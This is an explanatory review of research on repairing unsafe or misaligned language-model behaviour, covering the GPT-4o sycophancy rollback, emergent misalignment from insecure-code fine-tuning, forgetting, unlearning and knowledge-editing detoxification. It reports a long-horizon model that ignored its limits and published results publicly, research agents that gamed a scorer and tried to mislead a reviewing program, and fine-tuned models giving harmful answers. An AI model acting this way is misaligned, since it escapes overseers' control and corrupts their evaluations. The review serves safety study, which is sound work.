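OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the April changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that teams inside the company had examined HH and reached the firmer conclusion that its training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but neither account includes a controlled experiment, such as repeating the April training without the new reward, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two models.

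The new reward is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was already too flattering before the April update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the Sunday that the "last couple" of updates had caused the problem. Ordinary preference training can also make a model more sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 and found that selecting replies by its scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

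OpenAI had better evidence about a more unusual fault, which it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Investigators compared replies to the same tasks with and without these words, and found that a reward for sounding nerdy favoured replies with them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

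OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and some of its data contained references to goblins. Its version for programmers needed an instruction to suppress the habit. Restoring an old model does not fix the data used to train later models, so developers may have to trace a bad reward through several models to remove its effects.

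### Changes to releases, and a new failure in 2026

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. Experts' impressions could now stop a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

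*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model ignored limits on what it was allowed to do. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only on the company's internal chat. The existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and a test for sycophancy would not have caught it either.

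OpenAI first paused use of the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

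OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It gives no figures and acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test mainly concerned the monitoring, so it provides little evidence of how much the new training helped. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks after it restored access, though only a limited group was using the model.

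## Further training on narrow data and its effects elsewhere

OpenAI combined several changes in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Betley and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment with the same model. They fine-tuned it on one narrow task, writing insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

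### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

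The measured size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight questions it had selected afterwards, but 6 per cent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers in general.

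Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests made a difference because they give a non-malicious reason for the flawed code.

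Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and each had over 200 billion weights.

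Smaller models can also become misaligned, however. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with seven billion weights gave misaligned answers to general questions 4 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, but 20 to 26 per cent of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. The low rate among small open models may therefore be due as much to the code dataset as to the models.

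Stopping the training earlier often prevents misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after eight of the 40 steps, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. A safety team that fine-tunes a deployed model would need to save and test several intermediate versions to find where to stop.

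### The features involved

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, so the cause is not specific to code or to copying written examples.

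They then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe these activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and people can often tell what it means from the texts that activate it most.

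Wang and colleagues compared the features before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that had generally become more active. They tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the original model. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature directly.

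One explanation for why training on insecure code changes a model's behavior elsewhere is that the model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to supply flawed code without a warning. Strengthening that character therefore lowers the loss on the insecure code, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

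Later work supports this account but shows it is incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model it examined, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

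### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which brought its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, brought the score to 0.5 per cent. A small update can spread good changes as well as bad ones, and a safety team may not need an example of every fault it wants to correct.

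The model repaired by training on health advice largely lost its broad misalignment. But it was still more likely to write insecure code, the narrow behavior that had caused the misalignment, than the model repaired by training on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found more worrying evidence of misalignment remaining after further training. They fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, until the models showed almost no misalignment on standard tests. They then asked the same general questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. The rate was low, but the standard tests alone would have missed this misalignment.

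The educational control also had a hidden effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and then presented each test question as preparation for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but almost never did so when asked the ordinary questions. Developers who repair a model should therefore include tests that resemble the data that caused the fault.

### Four ways to limit side effects

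The oldest remedy is to mix other data with the new examples. If $D_{\text{new}}$ contains the corrections and $D_{\text{old}}$ contains examples of behaviour worth keeping, the developer trains on

$$D_{\text{train}} = D_{\text{new}} \cup D_{\text{old}}.$$

Any gradient step that damages the old behaviour now also raises the loss. Kaczér and colleagues added 5 per cent of ordinary conversations to their harmful datasets. They got better results by selecting conversations that a misaligned model found hard to predict. If $\ell_m$ is the average loss of several misaligned models on an answer and $\ell_a$ is that of the aligned model, the score is approximately

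$$s = \frac{\ell_m - \ell_a}{\ell_a}.$$

An answer with losses of 1.6 and 1.0 scores 0.6. The team removed refusals, because too many of them led to incoherent replies elsewhere, and trained on the highest-scoring answers that remained.

Another approach penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ:

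$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. The developer adds the divergence between the new and old policies to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty:

$$L(\theta) = \ell(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0).$$

Kaczér and colleagues compared these methods in two experiments. In one, they trained a model on bad legal advice and asked it general questions. In the other, they trained it on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, to see whether the methods also prevented useful learning. Each result comes from a single run.

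| Method | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Score on altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.3% | 22.7% | 30.0 |
| Random conversations added | 2.3% | 20.0% | 28.5 |
| Selected conversations added | 0.8% | 15.0% | 36.1 |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0 |

The KL penalty kept the answers coherent but stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. It did not hinder learning to answer questions in Faroese. A safety correction may be more like the arithmetic case, because it is meant to replace a confident answer with a different one, and this penalty applies to the same inputs as the correction.

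Mixing ordinary data into the narrow training set can leave misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when it was instructed to format its answers as Python, 25 per cent of them were misaligned. The model had apparently learned from the ordinary conversations when to behave well.

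Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed protecting individual weights in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Their method, elastic weight consolidation, first estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks. It then makes important weights more expensive to move:

$$L(\theta) = \ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

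Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ is its importance, measured by how strongly the old predictions respond to small changes in it. In the toy assistant with weights (2, 0), correcting the answer about mixing bleach cut the score for the harmless storage question from 2 to 1. If the first weight is nine times as important as the second, the smallest change, weighted by importance, that still fixes the fault gives weights of (1.8, −1.8), and the storage score falls only to 1.8.

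Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title, using altered pictures of handwritten digits. The method greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. It can protect only behaviour that the earlier data represents.

LoRA often reduces forgetting too. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model fully fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.414 on tests of its earlier abilities, while one trained with LoRA scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 and 0.567. LoRA may forget less simply because it learns less, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found an advantage even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. The advantage disappeared at high learning rates, where LoRA could forget more. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025),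 adding a penalty for changing important weights, as in elastic weight consolidation, preserved about four more percentage points of earlier performance.

A low-rank update can still affect a model's behavior well beyond the narrow data used for the update. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA to train all their open models, including the two that consistently became misaligned.

### Training on the model's own outputs

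Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself, and a program rewards the good ones. The two losses look similar:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y \mid x)], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y) \log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the written answers, and $A$ is how much better an answer scored than the model's other attempts. The main difference is where the answers $y$ come from.

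Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a simulated robot to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning consistently damaged them.

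Suppose an assistant answers a dangerous question with instructions 90 per cent of the time, a brief refusal 8 per cent of the time and a refusal with an explanation 2 per cent of the time. The overseers accept either refusal. Ideal reinforcement learning removes the instructions and keeps the ratio between the refusals, so 80 per cent of answers are brief refusals and 20 per cent are refusals with an explanation. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then log 10, or 2.3. If every written example contains an explanation, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards explaining every time, which would give a divergence of log 50, or 3.9. Both policies are safe, but supervised fine-tuning also changes the style of the refusals, though the overseers accepted either one.

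Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies and a reward of either 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the old policy. In their experiments, the divergence on the new task also predicted forgetting elsewhere, explaining 96 per cent of the variation in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in the language models. The total change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. These predictions used the divergence of the old policy from the new one, while the theorem concerns the opposite direction, but in the image classifier both directions predicted forgetting well.

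Learning from bad answers does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less, because a version that used only the model's own correct answers retained earlier abilities just as well. In the image classifier, supervised fine-tuning could even do better than reinforcement learning when it used labels calculated to be closest to the old policy.

Tests in 2026 support the main finding more than the explanation. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot policies on one task after another and found heavy forgetting when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also found very little forgetting with reinforcement learning. However, two of its other models that had drifted equally far from the original retained 83 and 95 per cent of their earlier performance, and the one that retained more had trained on its own outputs. The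 experiment was small and used a different measure of drift, so it qualifies the proposed law without refuting it.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training on correct examples can still cause forgetting. In its simple linear model, supervised training also fits the style of the examples, and this shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

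On-policy training has two limits for safety work. If the model never produces an acceptable answer, there is nothing to reward, so the developer has to supply some examples of acceptable answers first. The method also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward, even though it preserves old behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning just by rewarding wrong answers.

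### Removing one correction from the weights

If a trained-in correction turns out to be mistaken, the developer cannot just subtract it. Suppose a model with weights $\theta_0$ receives three corrections:

$$\theta_3 = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3.$$

The training program calculated $\Delta_2$ from weights that already contained $\Delta_1$, and $\Delta_3$ from weights that contained both, so subtracting $\Delta_1$ does not give the model that the second and third corrections alone would have produced. The same problem arises when a developer merges a patch into the weights and then fine-tunes them further. The remaining effects of the insecure code suggest that training the model in the opposite direction may only suppress the correction.

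The exact solution is to retrain the model without the unwanted examples. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which does this with less computation.

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and each shard into slices.
2. A program trains one model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition. The models never exchange updates.
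3. Every model receives each new input, and the system combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.

To remove an example, the developer finds its shard, loads the weights saved before training on the slice that contains it, and repeats the training from there without the example. With 20 equal shards, a single removal affects at most a twentieth of the system. The method saves less computation as requests accumulate. If 20 examples fall into shards at random, they affect about 13 of the 20 models on average, and 60 examples affect about 19.

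If all the examples for a safety correction are in one shard, the developer can remove the correction with little retraining, but only one model in 20 has learned it and the others will outvote that model. If the examples are in every shard, the correction works, but removing it means retraining every model. Placing corrections in the last slices would at least keep that retraining short.

Running 20 large language models for every reply would also be expensive. Each model is trained on less data, and *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that complex tasks need additional methods, such as starting from an already trained model, to limit the loss of accuracy. Developers who start from a trained model can still remove later corrections exactly, but they can't do the same for anything the shared starting model had learned.

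### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Finding a training method that repairs a fault without causing others usually takes many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned this search to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers were based. The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, social bias and privacy violations, each in an open model with roughly two to seven billion weights.

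Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, wrote down a proposed method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules barred the agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. Most methods instead used training data built partly from the small model's own outputs.

The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For every benchmark, a program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the new training had closed:

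$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed while neglecting a benchmark. It also rejected any model that had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

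For every failure, the method with the highest score also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, which simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Training against only one benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that a safety team needs several independent tests of the same failure.

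The best automated methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted proposals, but the conditions favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not see its results or revise it. The agents tested around 150 methods per failure, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. Some human ideas also scored zero because they damaged general abilities, a problem the researchers might have fixed after one test. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

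A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, while some imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewing program. None of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Benchmarks reduce this risk for known failures but cannot reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure. A model may also behave differently when it infers that it is being trained.

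In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It could change only the training data, and it tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and raised the model's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset using Petri scores, so the result covers only the ten failures in those audits. They did not test whether any of the study's repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

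## Safety corrections written directly into the weights

The agents that Chen and colleagues assigned to repair small models tried around 150 training methods for each fault, partly because it is hard to predict how the effects of further training will spread through shared weights. With locate-then-edit methods, the developer narrows the problem by looking for the part of the network that seems to produce the faulty answer, calculating a change to that part and leaving every other weight alone. Researchers first developed these methods to edit facts, such as which city a building is in, and later adapted them to unsafe replies.

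### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested which parts matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored the activations of one layer at one token. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks in the middle layers contributed far more than attention did.

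Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of these feed-forward networks as a store of key-value pairs. The first half of the network turns the subject's name into a list of numbers, the key $k$. A weight matrix $W$ then turns the key into a value, $Wk$, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the developer takes three steps.

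1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last token. This gives $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while the keys already in the store retrieve nearly the same values as before.

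If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the third step is a constrained least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The original $W$ is assumed to be the best fit to the old pairs, so $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat W$, and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint, gives

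$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, records which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text. Using its inverse reduces the change along those directions.

The formula protects common inputs by changing the scores of rare ones more, as the toy assistant with weights (2, 0) shows. The overseers want a score of 0 for the question about mixing bleach with ammonia, whose features are (1, 1). Suppose a sample of ordinary messages contains nine that mention bleach without asking about mixing, and one that asks about mixing without mentioning bleach. $C$ then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives weights of (1.8, −1.8), the same as elastic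 weight consolidation did. The harmless storage question again scores 1.8, but a question about mixing paint drops from 0 to −1.8, which is worse than the −1 after a plain gradient step.

The edit also affects other subjects. For any key $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda$ times the inner product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and $k$, so inputs with similar keys still get similar changes to their outputs.

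Meng and colleagues tested edited copies of GPT-2 XL on a standard set of factual questions. The copies gave the requested answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing.

### Many edits and protected directions

ROME inserts one key-value pair at a time. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) computes a new value for each of many facts, solves one least-squares problem for all of them, and spreads the change over weight matrices in several layers.

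AlphaEdit adds a stronger protection for old knowledge. Suppose $K_0$ contains the keys the developer wants to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the proposed change $\Delta$ by a projection $P$ that removes every direction used by those keys, so $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

In the toy assistant, protecting the storage question means only the second weight can change. The edit then gives weights of (2, −2), and the storage score stays at exactly 2. In a real layer, the stored keys point in so many directions that an exact projection could prevent any edit, so the method also allows changes in directions where those keys have only small components. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the knowledge represented in $K_0$.

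### An edit designed for unsafe replies

ROME needs a subject to look up, such as "Space Needle". A jailbreak may run to several paragraphs that give the model a role, promise a tip and ask a dangerous question near the end, and no single name in them explains the unsafe reply.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, proposed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) for such cases. It needs one attack, an unsafe reply and a safe reply. The program runs the model on both replies and picks the layer where their activations differ most:

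$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left\| h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \right\|_2.$$

It then adjusts only the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward network, using a few gradient steps on the loss

$$L = -c \log P_{W'}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x, s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid q, s) \,\|\, P_W(\cdot \mid q, s)\big).$$

The first term raises the probability of the safe reply to the attack $x$. The second keeps the model with edited weights $W'$ close to its old behaviour on an ordinary question $q$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The symbol $s$ is a short instruction that the developer adds to every user message. The instruction itself helps the model refuse unsafe requests, so the correction is not entirely in the weights.

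The evidence for DINM's choice of layer is weaker than the evidence Meng and colleagues had for theirs. They restored activations and found that the answer returned. DINM only measures where the model's internal representations of two texts differ, and a layer can represent safe and unsafe replies differently without causing the model to produce either.

The team tested DINM with 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts. The table shows the percentage of safe replies from Llama 2 7B Chat after one edit. FT-L, a simpler method, fine-tunes one layer and limits how far each weight may move.

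| Attack used for the test | Before | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the edit | 44 | 98 | 96 |
| Same attack prompt, new question | 47 | 97 | 97 |
| New attack prompt, same question | 22 | 47 | 77 |
| New attack prompt and new question | 21 | 39 | 78 |

The FT-L model had apparently learned to recognise one attack prompt. DINM did much better when the prompt changed, which is more useful because attackers can rewrite their prompts. On Mistral 7B, DINM raised the share of safe replies to entirely new attacks from 49 to 94 per cent.

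An edit this broad is closer to a general instruction to refuse than to a correction of one behaviour. Wang and colleagues checked for side effects with trivia questions, a summarisation task and a fluency score, which drops when a model repeats itself. Mistral's trivia score fell from 51.2 to 47.5 and its summarisation score from 16.4 to 13.0, while fluency fell on both models. Neither the trivia nor the summarisation task tests whether the model still answers harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as the chemistry teacher's question about bleach.

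### Safe replies that were only repeated words

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, read the replies that a safety classifier had passed. When asked how to hack a cash machine, some edited models just wrote "Car. Car. Car. Car." The classifier accepted such replies because they contain nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification.

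They tested DINM and FT-M, an improved version of FT-L, on six models with seven or eight billion weights, and wrote a program to detect extreme repetition. In the first experiment, they applied DINM to each model with the same settings and 50 attacks. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B produced almost only repeated words. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition.

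The same pattern appeared across five learning rates and up to 15 editing steps. Stronger edits generally left fewer unsafe replies but more repetition. On Mistral 7B, large learning rates removed nearly all the unsafe replies but made the output highly repetitive, while small ones reduced unsafe replies only to a moderate level, regardless of the number of steps. Qwen2 7B avoided the problem with DINM but not with FT-M, so the result depends on the combination of model and method.

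When an edited model answers every dangerous question with "Car", the repetition is a sign that the edit has damaged its ability to write. The model is arguably safe on those questions, and an overseer might accept it briefly in an emergency, but classifier scores don't show whether a model has learned to refuse or has been damaged. Dong and colleagues therefore counted repetitive replies as failures along with unsafe ones, and used that count to choose new settings for each model. The best learning rates for DINM differed tenfold between models. Even these settings gave different results on a second set of English attacks, so a developer cannot rely on settings chosen with one small test set.

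### Several corrections and nine languages

To test whether a model keeps its earlier corrections, Dong and colleagues made ten DINM edits in sequence, each for a different attack, and tested all ten attacks after every edit. Only Llama 2 7B showed the steady fall in failures expected if the corrections were compatible.

The output of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became repetitive as edits accumulated. Ministral 8B kept writing normally but gave more unsafe replies, apparently because later edits interfered with earlier ones. Qwen2 7B, which had done best with single edits, got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used only one random order of ten attacks, so eight is not a general limit. However, a safety team could easily receive more than ten reports in a week.

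For the language tests, the team translated 100 attacks from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Each edit started from the original model. These are the numbers of unsafe replies from Qwen2 7B, out of 100:

| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 |
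| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 |

Two people who read both languages checked these replies and agreed with the automatic classifier at least 95 per cent of the time.

DINM edits made in English carried over to Chinese on this model. On most of the other models, English edits transferred poorly to other languages, and edits made directly in Bengali or Hindi also worked poorly. In a few languages, DINM made Ministral less safe. The FT-M rows are harder to interpret because editing in English appears to have helped more with Chinese attacks than editing in Chinese did. Some of the apparent improvement may be pseudo-detoxification, since the counts exclude repetition. Overall, Dong and colleagues found little sign that FT-M edits transfer between languages.

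### Where a single edit worked

The best evidence for correcting unsafe behaviour by editing weights directly comes from applying DINM to Qwen2 7B. Each edit took 13 gradient steps on one weight matrix, using one attack, a safe and an unsafe reply to it, and an ordinary question to limit side effects. A team could prepare such an edit as soon as it had confirmed a report of unsafe behaviour, without collecting thousands of examples or training a separate editing network. The edited model needs no extra memory or computation when it runs, apart from what a short added instruction requires.

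Single factual edits can hold up reasonably well in realistic use too. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then let the models reply normally. A refined version of ROME corrected 69 per cent of these answers in Llama 3 8B, compared with an 88 per cent success rate on a standard set of artificial facts.

The tuning that edits require reduces their advantage in speed. Dong and colleagues searched up to 75 combinations of learning rate and number of steps for each pairing of model and method. They also limited the language tests to 100 attacks because editing for each one separately took so much computing. A team that wants an edit ready within hours would have to do that search in advance, on the model it has deployed, and count nonsensical output as failure. An edit could then serve as a stopgap for a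 few urgent faults until the next round of training.

### A thousand edits in a row

Earlier research often reported success rates near 96 per cent for single edits. When Yang and colleagues tested six methods on real questions, the average for Llama 2 7B Chat was 38.5 per cent. Much of the difference came from how researchers ran the tests. The usual test gives the model the correct preceding words before it produces each new word, and stops the answer at the length of the correct one. Neither is possible in ordinary use, where the program doesn't have the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. The usual test would have cut off the repetition and counted the answer as right.

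Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another and tested the result on three models. FT-M gave the right answer to 40.5 per cent of the edited questions but preserved only about 9 per cent of the answers to unrelated ones. ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added component, left every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2 per cent of its corrections worked in realistic use. The paper reports an average of 9.3 per cent for all the methods except FT-M, but its table yields that figure only when FT-M is included. The average without FT-M is about 3 per cent.

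MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30 per cent on 1,000 edits at any batch size tested. In a smaller experiment, MEMIT made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well at first but deteriorated with every later batch, and each new batch was less successful than the one before.

Standard tests can fail to detect even the destruction of a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested five pairings of a model with an updating method and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a test with four options per question. After 1,000 sequential edits, three pairings scored about as well as guessing. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 62.8 to 27.5 per cent, and MEMIT on Mistral 7B ended at 24.3 per cent. An aggressive form of LoRA, which is fine-tuning rather than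 a locate-then-edit method, ended at 21.3 per cent on Mistral. MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5 per cent.

Measured edit success was 1.00 throughout these runs. The usual measure checks only whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model can pass even if it can no longer answer anything else sensibly. The usual locality checks also looked normal.

These results come from a single-author preprint and have not yet been reproduced. Anand used the published settings, except that he estimated the matrix $C$ from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000 to save computing time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both use that estimate to protect existing knowledge, so the smaller sample may have contributed to their collapse. It cannot explain the failure of LoRA, which does not use the estimate.

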